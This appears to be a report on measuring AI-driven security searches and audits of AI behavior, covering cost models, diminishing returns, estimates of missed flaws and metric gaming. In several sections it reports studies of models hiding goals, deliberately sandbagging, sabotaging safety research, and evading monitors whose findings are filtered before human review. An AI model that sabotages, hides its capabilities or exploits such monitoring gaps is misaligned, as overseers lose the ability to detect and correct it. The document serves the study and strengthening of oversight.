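The figure of 271 is a good outcome measure because it counts repairs, but it doesn't show how many candidates Mozilla's engineers rejected, how many confirmed flaws they left open or how long the work took. For the earlier Firefox search, we know that Mozilla accepted 22 of 112 reports. Without a similar breakdown for Mythos, we can't tell whether the newer model was right more often or just produced more reports to check.

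Anthropic says that Mozilla's total was more than ten times what it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that the later search was more productive, but the model may not be the only reason. Mozilla could also have searched more of the code or assigned more people.

### What carries over to audits of AI behavior

A developer that audits its own model is more like Mozilla than curl, because the same company finds and fixes the problems. The shortage of volunteer maintainers matters much less in that case. But the developer also has no one like Stenberg, who can publicly reject a finding and has no stake in the auditor's success rate. Outsiders could question Glasswing's 94.2% partly because independent maintainers had published their own verdicts.

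The 94.2% figure is not a sound basis for predicting how often an automated audit of AI behavior will be right. Many of Glasswing's published flaws are memory errors, such as a program writing past the end of the space set aside for its data. Testing tools can detect these errors automatically, and a reviewer can rerun the input that causes them, but no comparable tool can establish that a model deceived a user.

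The sampling problem does carry over, since people who audit AI behavior also tend to read the worst transcripts first. Disputes over what counts as a real finding carry over too, and they will probably be worse for AI behavior than they were for curl. A software project can write down which attacks it tries to prevent, and Apache's experience suggests that this helps. The nearest equivalent for a model is the developer's description of how it should behave, which leaves more to interpretation. Auditors should at least record separately whether the behavior occurred and whether it broke the developer's rules, just as curl's maintainers separated bugs from vulnerabilities.

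A ledger of hashes would suit AI audits because publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed is dangerous. A developer could post the hash on the day of the discovery and reveal the details once the jailbreak no longer worked. To let outsiders check the success rate too, the developer would have to post a hash for every candidate before anyone reviewed it, including those it later rejected. Glasswing's ledger leaves out most candidates, so outsiders can check what happened to the findings Anthropic chose to report but not how it chose them.

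## Calculating the cost of a confirmed or fixed issue

The cost per issue, which a program's fix rate doesn't show, depends on which costs the program includes and which issues it counts. The program with the cheapest findings may also have the most expensive fixes, because people have to check everything the models report.

### The cost model

Pesoli and colleagues divide the total cost of a search for software flaws into five parts:

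total cost = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

| Symbol | What the money pays for | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| C_G | Generating candidate findings | q × (T_in × r_in + T_out × r_out) + C_tools |
| C_V | Validating them, including merging duplicates | N_c × h_v × w_v |
| C_I | Proving that the real ones do harm | N_s × h_i × w_i |
| C_R | Packaging repairs, with tests and an explanation for reviewers | N_s × h_r × w_r |
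| C_T | Triage: prioritizing, disclosing, reviewing and shipping | N_s × h_t × w_t |

q is the number of runs. T_in and T_out are the average numbers of input and output tokens per run, r_in and r_out are their prices per token, and C_tools covers other costs such as test machines. N_c is the number of candidates, and N_s is the number of those that turn out to be real. Each h is the number of hours a step takes per finding, and each w is the hourly cost of the person doing it.

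If π_s is the confirmation rate, then N_s = N_c × π_s, and the cost per confirmed issue is:

(C_G + C_V) ÷ (N_c × π_s)

Failed runs stay in C_G and false alarms stay in C_V, so the confirmed issues carry the cost of both.

For an issue with proven impact, the model adds C_I to the numerator and multiplies the denominator by π_e, the share of real flaws that an attacker could exploit. For an accepted fix, it adds C_R and C_T instead of C_I and divides by all the real flaws. This understates the cost per fix if some flaws stay open, so dividing by the number fixed is better.

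The model also suits audits of AI behavior. In these audits, proving impact would mean showing that a bad behavior could occur in real use, and packaging a repair could mean preparing training data and a retest.

### The cost of Programs A and B

Suppose the two invented programs each pay $200 per distinct finding for validation, and merging duplicates is free. Program A has 400 distinct findings to validate and Program B has 120.

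| | A | B | A, tokens ten times cheaper | B, tokens ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $100,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Validation | $80,000 | $24,000 | $80,000 | $24,000 |
| Token cost per candidate | $100 | $400 | $10 | $40 |
| Cost per confirmed issue | $1,800 | $933 | $900 | $333 |
| Cost per fixed issue, before repair costs | $9,000 | $1,400 | $4,500 | $500 |

At today's prices, each candidate from A costs a quarter as much as one from B, but each confirmed issue costs about twice as much and each fixed issue more than six times as much.

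Including repair costs narrows the relative gap in cost per fixed issue. If each repair took $2,000 of engineers' time, a fixed issue would cost $11,000 in A and $3,400 in B. A's figure is high partly because 80 of its confirmed issues are still open. If engineers eventually fixed every confirmed issue in both programs, the cost per fixed issue, excluding repairs, would fall to $1,800 in A and $933 in B.

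If tokens become ten times cheaper, A's cost per confirmed issue only halves, while B's falls by 64%. A has to check four findings for each real one, and cheaper tokens don't lower the cost of checking. Even with free tokens, A would pay $800 per confirmed issue and B $267.

People often respond to cheaper tokens by using more of them. If A kept spending $100,000 on tokens and got ten times as many findings of the same quality, validating them would cost $800,000.

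Validation could also become cheaper if models did more of it. AI auditors already check many of their own ideas before reporting anything. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, analyzed 300 searches in which one model looked for flaws in open-source software. Checking a suspected flaw cost 11.1 times as much as forming the suspicion, and checking took 73.8% of the budget. False leads can take up much of an AI auditor's checking effort. The token bill already includes this checking, so it gets cheaper as token prices fall.

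Models can take over some of the later checking too. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replayed each crash that an AI agent reported and had a model judge the evidence. People reviewed 277 reports that the judge had accepted and overturned only one. Validation will probably stay expensive for longer in audits of AI behavior, where there is no crash to replay.

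### Estimates for Mythos and Firefox

Public reports rarely include all the numbers needed to calculate the cost of a confirmed or fixed issue. Anthropic's thousand runs of Mythos Preview cost under $20,000 in total and produced "several dozen" findings. If that means 24 findings, each cost less than $833 before validation, and if it means 48, less than $417. The run that found a much-publicized flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost under $50, not counting the failed runs.

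Anthropic published the number of reports from the earlier Firefox search but not their cost. Pesoli and colleagues therefore assume that the 112 reports cost $5,000 to $20,000 to generate and that each took half an hour to two hours to validate, at $100 to $250 an hour. Each of the 22 accepted vulnerabilities would then have cost $227 to $909 to generate and $255 to $2,545 to validate, or roughly $480 to $3,450 in total. If only the 14 that Mozilla rated high severity are counted, the total would be about $760 to $5,430 each.

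These ranges are too wide for comparing suppliers. They do show that validation can easily cost as much as the search.

Proving impact can also be expensive. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws and got two crude exploits. Both ran in a test environment with some security features removed, and Firefox's normal defenses would have stopped them.

### Average and marginal cost

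The average cost of an issue is the total cost divided by the number of issues. The marginal cost is the cost of finding one more issue, which matters more to someone deciding whether to continue a search.

The two can differ widely. For example, in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested monitors for AI agents on 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of which were unsafe. A monitor that read every action caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and used 47,800 tokens per run. Another, which used rules to choose which actions to read, caught 72.8% and used 14,600 tokens per run.

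The selective monitor used an average of about 37,000 tokens for each unsafe run it caught. Reading everything caught seven more unsafe runs but used about 700,000 extra tokens for each of them, 19 times the selective monitor's average. It also raised about four more false alarms.

Those seven catches could still be worth the money if one of them is an agent about to delete a company's records. But more than half of the test runs were unsafe. Few runs are unsafe in ordinary use, so each catch would cost far more.

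### Diminishing returns

The best-known evidence on how much effort each additional flaw takes to find comes from fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of partly random inputs to other software to make it crash. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated extra machines by rescaling time, so that 64 minutes on one machine counted as one minute on 64. This assumes that coordinating the machines adds no overhead, so the results are optimistic.

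Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same flaws. With 512 machines, crashes that took one machine almost six hours to find would take less than a minute. Finding new flaws was much harder, because each additional flaw found within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines.

Böhme and Falk illustrate this with a company that finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines and then finds five critical flaws in a month on 2.5 million. After fixing those, the company would find at most about five more in a month, even on 250 million machines.

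Their explanation is that a few flaws are easy to trigger and a great many are hard. If p_i is the chance that one random input triggers flaw i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is:

Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)ⁿ]

Flaws with a large p_i turn up early, which leaves the rare ones. If each flaw is half as likely as the one before, finding the next takes about twice as many inputs. This doesn't hold if all flaws are equally likely or only one is left. It also depends on the fuzzer staying the same, and practitioners pointed out to Böhme and Falk that a better fuzzer can help far more than extra machines.

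An AI auditor is less random than a fuzzer, because it can reason about what it has already tried. Kim and colleagues measured whether it runs into the same limit when it searches software. They gave seven models 3 million output tokens for each of 12 components of Windows. The results for xAI's Grok 4.7 look like classic diminishing returns:

| Output tokens per component | Reports | New flaws | Token cost per new flaw | Cost per new flaw with validation |
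|---|---|---|---|---|
| First million | 18 | 18 | $76 | $276 |
| Second million | 12 | 6 | $229 | $629 |
| Third million | 12 | 1 | $1,373 | $3,773 |
| All three | 42 | 25 | $165 | $501 |

The costs for each million assume that Grok's total bill of $4,120 was spread evenly, and the last column adds the invented $200 for validating each report. Including validation makes the cost rise much more steeply because Grok's reports were also getting worse. It is hard to tell from the average of $501 that the last flaw cost over seven times as much.

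OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol broke this pattern, finding 51 flaws in the first million, 22 in the second and 43 in the third. Across all seven models, the last third of the budget produced 73 of the 248 flaws (29%), so returns had barely diminished overall. Each model searched each component only once, so some of Sol's late rise could be chance. Even so, stopping Sol after the second million would have missed more than a third of the flaws it found.

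Larger budgets helped less in *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), which tested AI agents on flaws in the rules that applications enforce, such as rules about who may do what. The main experiment limited each attempt to 20 minutes and $5. When the researchers raised those limits for 160 attempts, eight succeeded, but five of the eight finished within the original limits. Seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved.

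There is less evidence about audits of AI models. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI investigator that tried to uncover a hidden goal in a model trained to conceal it. A single investigator succeeded 13% of the time, often because it fixated on an early idea. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. At 13% each, four independent investigators would get at least one right answer about 43% of the time, so if "many" means more than four, the extra ones added little. Another Anthropic agent, which red-teamed models, found seven of ten planted behaviors but left people with many transcripts to review, so validating its findings could be expensive.

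*GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an automated red-teaming system succeeded more often when it had more compute. With the same number of queries, it also succeeded more often when it adapted each attack to the last result than when it made independent attempts. But the paper measures how often at least one attack works, not how often the system finds new kinds of failure.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that finding new kinds of failure in language models becomes exponentially more expensive, while finding failures of known kinds stays cheap. The exponential cost follows from an assumption that the number of known kinds grows only with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. This pattern is a plausible parallel to fuzzing, but it still needs to be measured.

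A program can lower the marginal cost by choosing where to search next. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies prompts that a model has handled correctly in a few tries but might still fail. Testing all of them many more times would be expensive. The paper finds that features of the prompts help predict which ones have hidden failures, so a program can concentrate its extra tests on those.

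### Verification burden

An alternative to searching for flaws is to prove that a program has none of a certain kind. The proof shows mathematically that the program meets its specification, and a computer can check it. Under one proposal, researchers who use AI to write such proofs would publish their verification burden:

verification burden = cost of proving the program correct ÷ cost of writing it

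If an AI agent uses 100 tokens to write a program with basic tests and 1,000 to prove it correct, the burden is 10. People wrote the seL4 operating-system kernel and proved it correct by hand. The code took about 4 person-years and the proofs about 20, so the burden was about 5.

This matters for oversight because overseers usually have a smaller budget than the AI systems they oversee. With a burden of 10, they can't afford to prove everything an AI coding agent writes, but they could prove a small, critical part, such as the software that keeps the agent inside its test enclosure. The burden probably varies a lot between kinds of program, so researchers would need to publish the spread as well as the median, and name the model and tools they used. They should also report the cost of the first proof separately from the cost of repairing it after each update.

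An oversight program could publish a similar ratio for its findings. If it spends $250 on tokens and $200 on validation for each distinct finding, its ratio of validation cost to token cost is 0.8. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the ratio rises to 8, even though validation costs the same as before. The ratio is useful for planning how many reviewers to hire, but readers need both costs to see which one changed.

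### Severity weights and easy targets

A cost per issue treats a harmless crash and a complete takeover as equal. Severity weights correct for this:

severity-weighted cost = total cost ÷ sum of (weight × number of issues) over all severity levels

The choice of weights can decide which program looks better. If all 20 of Program A's fixes were serious and weighted 16, and all 60 of Program B's were minor and weighted 1, A would cost $563 per weighted fix and B would cost $1,400.

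Kim and colleagues weighted each type of flaw by the most that Microsoft's bug bounty usually pays for it. A flaw that gives an ordinary user full control counts for $8,000, and one that only crashes the machine for $500. Grok 4.7 cost slightly less per flaw than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at $165 against $175. But Opus cost less per $1,000 of estimated bounty, at $61 against $72, because a larger share of the flaws it found were serious.

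Bounties are a reasonable source of weights because a buyer set them before the search. AI behavior has no comparable price list, so a developer would have to choose its own weights and should do so before seeing the results. It should also publish the unweighted counts for each severity level, so readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

A low cost per issue can also mean that a program searched where flaws were easy to find. In the Windows experiment, three of the 12 components accounted for 75% of the flaws. All three read data from disk images, files that hold the contents of a whole disk. If every component cost the same to search, a flaw cost about $35 in those three and $315 in the other nine. A program that searched only the three would look nine times as efficient as one that searched only the other nine, but it would leave the code that handles network traffic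 unexamined.

Auditors should therefore report costs separately for each part of the system they search, such as chat, coding and long tasks with tools for an AI model. A rising cost per issue in one area may be a good sign, since flaws become harder to find as engineers fix the obvious ones. It could also mean that the auditors are getting worse, and readers can't tell which from the cost alone.

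## Estimating what the program missed

A program that finds few problems may have searched a safe system well or an unsafe system badly. Its number of findings, fix rate and cost per issue can look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an estimate of how many problems the program missed. Planted problems, the overlap between two auditors' findings and a long run of clean trials can each provide an estimate, but every such estimate relies on assumptions that the results can't confirm.

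### Planting known problems

If a program catches 30 of the 50 problems planted in a seeded test, its detection rate is 60%. Suppose the same search also produced 90 confirmed issues that nobody had planted. If the program finds real problems as easily as planted ones, then:

estimated total = confirmed issues ÷ detection rate = 90 ÷ 0.6 = 150

About 60 real problems would still be undiscovered. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 50 planted problems. The Wilson interval for 30 out of 50 is 46% to 72%, which puts the total number of real problems between about 125 and 195.

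A larger error can come from planted problems that are too easy. People tend to plant the kinds of problem they can think of, and auditors tend to look for the same kinds. If the program has found 90 real problems and catches 60% of planted ones, the estimate is that it missed 60. But if it catches only 30% of real problems, there are 300 and it has missed 210.

Planted problems are more useful when they are modeled on real ones, especially any that earlier searches missed, and when people outside the audit team plant them. The program should report a detection rate for each type and severity of planted problem, and leave these problems out of its count of confirmed issues. Someone also needs to check that each planted problem is present, because training meant to give a model a bad behavior can fail. *AuditBench* tested each of its models in 50 scenarios designed to bring out the model's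 hidden behavior.

### Comparing two auditors

Two independent auditors can provide an estimate without any planted problems. Suppose one finds 40 confirmed issues and the other finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's issues, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. Its 30 issues would then be half of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the auditors found 50 distinct issues, so about 10 remain unseen. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. In this example, the usual 95% interval for the total is about 50 to 70 issues, so anywhere from zero to 20 could remain unseen.

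Software engineers have used this method since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. Two inspectors may be too few, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable results at four. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) distinguishes versions of the method by whether they allow for differences in testers' skill and in how easy bugs are to find. The simple formula above works when auditors differ in skill, but it underestimates the total if some issues are much easier to find than others, because both auditors will find the easy ones.

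Auditors that share an AI model are likely to have this problem. Suppose a system has 100 issues and the shared model can't recognize 40 of them. If the auditors' lists are the same as before, the estimate is still 60.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If reviewers fail to notice that five of the 20 shared findings match, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 80. False findings also raise it, so the lists should include only confirmed issues. The estimate is also too high if the auditors look in different places. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an attempt to count citations by searching for labels and for names. Authors normally use one or the other, so the two lists had little overlap and the estimate was inflated.

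An experiment with AI agent logs shows how much the estimate depends on having two different kinds of evidence. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used overlap to count actions missing from every log, which a reported monitoring coverage figure would leave out. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and shut down the software that forwarded the logs, so some entries never arrived. A separate ledger recorded the true count.

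When Theodoro compared the logs with a record of what had changed in the system by the end, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. With only two logs to compare, the interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs, because the same outages had removed entries from both logs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical problems, and counting those as failures would lower the first figure from 97% to 90%.

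The estimate can also fail without any warning. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end-state record couldn't show. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. Theodoro therefore gives six conditions to check in the design of the logs:

1. No trusted counter already numbers every action. If one does, it is better to use the counter.
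2. Reviewers can match records of the same action exactly.
3. At least two logs list every action separately, whichever route it took, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
4. One record is of a different kind from the others.
5. Actions that the logs lose together are as visible in that record as all other actions.
6. The interval allows for losses that come in blocks.

An audit of a model's behavior needs similar variety. The same auditor model, run twice with different prompts, would probably miss the same kinds of problems both times. Comparing its findings with problems users reported might work better, if reviewers can tell which reports describe the same issue.

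### What a clean run can rule out

The 3 ÷ n rule for retesting a repair also applies to a first search. After 3,000 randomly chosen conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. At that rate, a product that handles 10 million conversations a day would have about 10,000 failures a day.

The limit comes from the chance that a model with failure rate p passes n independent trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this chance for test sets of different sizes:

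| True failure rate | Passes 520 prompts | Passes 2,100 prompts | Passes 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100. If a model has no failures on AdvBench, that is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%. But a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still pass all 520 more often than not.

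These limits apply to real use only if the trials resemble it. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to each other and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. Unless there is reason to think the model behaves similarly on both kinds of prompt, a test that finds no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. The test prompts may still resemble real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests for comparison.

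### Counting independent cases

Related trials provide less evidence than independent ones. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them will probably handle the rest. A common correction divides the number of trials by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. If 3,000 prompts came from 300 templates and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The test then provides as much information as about 1,580 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.19%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that accounts for the dependence directly.

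The same correction can erase an apparent difference between two auditors. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested AI code reviewers on eight cases with planted defects, running each reviewer three times per case. A reviewer that made two passes over the code found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, while a single-pass reviewer found it in 14. If the runs were independent, the p-value would be 0.017, meaning that equally good reviewers would show a gap this large less than 2% of the time.

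But the three runs on a case were not independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of reviewer and case, the reviewer either found the defect every time or missed it every time. Counted by case, the two-pass reviewer did better on five, equally well on three and worse on none. If the two reviewers were equally good, one of them would win all five untied cases 6.25% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), which is above the usual 5% threshold. Counting by case also raised the p-value for another apparent difference, between 18 and 9 defects found in 24 runs, from 0.019 to 0.109.

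The two-pass reviewer may still be better, but eight cases are too few to show it. Kwon estimates that a convincing test would need 12 to 25 cases, and rerunning the same eight wouldn't fix the problem.

### Tests on models with planted flaws

Researchers have run seeded tests of people and AI agents that audit models. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. Three found that the model had learned to exploit flaws in how it was scored during training. People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave the same model to AI agents.

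*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately underperform. It cautions that ten models and one team of auditors can't give quantitative guarantees, and reports that people still detected these models better than agents did.

*AuditBench* allowed much larger tests. It gave models each hidden behavior through either example conversations or documents describing the behavior, then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Even when the agent succeeded, someone using it on a real model could therefore have up to nine wrong guesses to rule out.

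| Test | Auditor | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auditing game | Human teams | 3 of 4 teams |
| Anthropic's auditing agents | One AI agent | 13% |
| Anthropic's auditing agents | Many AI agents, with findings pooled | 42% |
| *AuditBench* | AI agent that could only chat with the model | 35.5% |
| *AuditBench* | AI agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% |

These rates depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. Averaged across tools, agents in *AuditBench* succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, though the groups differed only in how they were trained to show the same behaviors. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that developed a bad behavior by accident, so a developer that tested its auditors on only one group could be badly wrong about how much they miss.

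Different tools also found different behaviors. When the agent could only chat with the model, it identified deference to users in 17 of 64 runs and a hidden concern for animals in 60. With summaries from the auditing tool Petri, it identified deference in 41 runs and the concern for animals in 37. Using both approaches would probably catch more behaviors than using the better one twice.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that what an automated auditor brings out in a model can also depend on the context the auditor gets. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to reveal hidden behaviors, without knowing their triggers, by briefly training the model on a small, fixed set of examples. The method worked in controlled tests but still needs comparison with other auditing methods.

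### Sabotaged research

The newest test, from November 2026, used flaws planted in records of AI safety research instead of in a model. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a researcher investigate ten questions honestly, then again while trying to reach a false conclusion. This produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones, with 33 planted flaws.

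Twenty-five people audited the records, with 90 minutes for each one, help from AI and the option to run experiments. They fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of their chances to do so. Claude Fable 5.1, which couldn't run experiments, did so in 32%. People did little better than chance at telling which records contained sabotage. If you pick one audit of a sabotaged record and one of an honest record at random, the auditor of the sabotaged record gave the higher probability of sabotage 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

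Auditors who found one flaw could still miss others. In one record, four of five people fully identified one major flaw, but none identified the other two, even partially. Across all the human and AI audits, 13 of the 33 flaws were never fully identified.

These results also show how an overlap estimate can be too low. People fully identified 14 flaws between them, and the AI auditors identified six more. If the AI auditors also identified at least half of the people's 14, comparing the two lists would give an estimate of at most 26 flaws, but there were 33. The two groups' findings weren't independent, because some flaws were hard for everyone to find and the people had read AI-written audits.

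The saboteur had also rated how easy each attack would be to catch. No auditor identified any part of the two attacks rated hardest to catch. That is a tiny sample, but a model that can choose when to misbehave may be caught less often than planted flaws are on average. However, this saboteur knew the honest result in advance, and a real one might not.

Sabotage would presumably be much rarer in real use than in this test, where it affected half of the assignments, so most alarms would be false. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of records were sabotaged, an audit that rated sabotage at least 50% likely would be correct only about 1.6% of the time.

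### Monitoring of internal agents

Developers use planted problems to test the monitors that watch their own AI agents. They write synthetic attacks, which are invented records of an agent doing something harmful, and check whether the monitor flags them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), by the AI governance research organization GovAI, covers monitoring that reviews actions after they happen. It concludes that outsiders can't judge how well this monitoring works from what companies publish. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about it.

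Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged record before any person sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every record that employees had independently flagged. From this, the two-auditor formula would estimate that the monitor missed nothing, but that estimate could be wrong if employees notice only obvious misbehavior, because the monitor could flag everything they flag and still miss everything subtle.

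GovAI recommends that companies take five measures:

1. Report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review.
3. Report the share of those that reviewers escalate.
4. Report the delay between an attack and its detection.
5. Make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real misaligned AI might attempt.

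Multiplying the first three figures gives an estimate of how much of the misbehavior a company would act on. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks, later filters pass on 70% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they see. The company could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate, but only about 50% of attacks would lead to action. If it monitored 80% of its agents' work and attacks were spread evenly, the share would fall to about 40%.

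Because models are becoming harder to monitor, as Taylor and colleagues found, a company also needs to repeat the test for each new one.

### What red-team results can prove

One reproduced failure proves that a model can fail. A clean result is harder to interpret because it depends on how likely the red team was to succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptably safe one. If those chances are q₁ and q₀, Kaur measures the evidence from n clean attempts by the ratio:

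((1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀))ⁿ

Suppose a red team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. It would then fail to break 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, so a failure lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence about whether a model's failure rate is 0.1% or half that. But if the red team would also break 85% of safe models, its failure to break a model lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so a high success rate against unsafe models doesn't by itself make a clean result strong evidence of safety.

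To estimate q₁, the red team needs to try its methods on models known to have the problem. Kaur writes that developers often build such models but almost never report the red team's success rate against them. The rate may also be too high if the model recognizes that it is being tested and hides what it can do. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires models known to be acceptably safe.

Kaur also warns against counting every prompt in a red-team campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, has completed one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different person or random seed.

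Fixed test sets are most useful for common failures. It takes 458 clean results to shift the odds tenfold from a failure rate of 1% toward one of 0.5%. The same shift from 0.01% toward 0.005% takes 46,049. If the failure rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean results can't double the odds in favor of a rate half as high. To rule out catastrophic failures this rare, developers would need other evidence, such as results from red teams that are much better at telling safe models from unsafe ones.

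### Comparing attack success rates

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which an attack worked. A lower rate does not by itself show that a model is safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together make comparing rates meaningful: the rates must measure comparable things, and they must measure them accurately.

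The number of attempts can violate the first condition. One published comparison gave success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 attempts at each harmful request and the older one had a single final attempt. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tried repeating plain harmful requests 50 times, with a setting that makes answers more random. This worked on 83% of requests to one Llama 2 model. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. A new jailbreak method should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

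The test requests can break the second condition. One set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one in ten of the requests in the set's political activities category. A model could score badly on such a test by being reasonably helpful.

Judges can also make equally safe models look different. If a is the true success rate, the average measured rate is:

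measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × a) + (share of failed attacks it wrongly counts × (1 − a))

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models. On the first model's answers, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second model's answers, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, so reporting its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors caused the difference.

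Red teams should therefore check the judge against human verdicts separately for each model and attack method. If they know both error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true success rate. In this example, the corrected rate is 50% for both models.

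## How each measure can be gamed and what limits the damage

A faulty judge can distort an attack success rate even when everyone wants the true figure. When pay, budgets or reputations depend on a number, people also have a reason to raise it without improving the oversight. Counts of tokens, findings, confirmed issues and fixes can all be gamed this way, but the defenses differ.

### Four ways a measure can fail

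Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms, and the first three need no dishonesty.

Regressional failure means rewarding luck. If a score is true quality plus noise, the top scorers tend to be both good and lucky. Suppose a developer tests 20 AI auditors on 50 planted problems, and each would catch 60% in the long run. The best of the 20 will score about 73% on average, although none is better than the others. Any inexact measure has this fault. Retesting the winner on fresh problems corrects the score, but it requires building a second set.

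Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary values fails at extreme ones. A program with a confirmation rate of 75% probably checks its findings more carefully than one with 25%, but a program with 100% may be reporting only indisputable findings and dropping real problems that are hard to prove.

Causal failure occurs when a manager changes the measure without changing whatever made it useful. For example, requiring long reports won't make auditors careful, even though careful auditors may write long reports. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for AI, in which a learned judge may score long answers highly because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

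Adversarial failure requires someone whose goals differ from those of the people using the measure. In a well-known story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A red-teamer who earns a fee per jailbreak can similarly submit one trick in 40 wordings. Defining what counts as one issue before the search starts prevents this, though someone then has to apply the definition to every submission.

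The damage from selecting for high scores depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that selection does very little damage if the errors follow a normal distribution. If very large errors are common enough, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. This suggests more caution with raw counts than with rates, because one AI scan can return thousands of findings but a rate can't exceed 100%.

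### Why rewarding one task weakens another

People who do several tasks may neglect the ones that nobody measures. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows when this makes a fixed wage better than performance pay.

Suppose a red-teamer is willing to work 40 hours a week for a salary and doesn't mind how they are split between two tasks. The tasks are running known attacks, which produces findings a manager can count, and looking for new kinds of failure, which produces nothing countable for months. Suppose also that the value of the week's work is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other.

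| Pay | Hours on known attacks | Hours on new kinds of failure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, with a request to split the time evenly | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Salary plus a bonus per finding | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, the bonus adds ten hours of work but leaves all of the work without value. Even a small bonus has this effect, because an hour on known attacks then always pays better than an hour on anything else.

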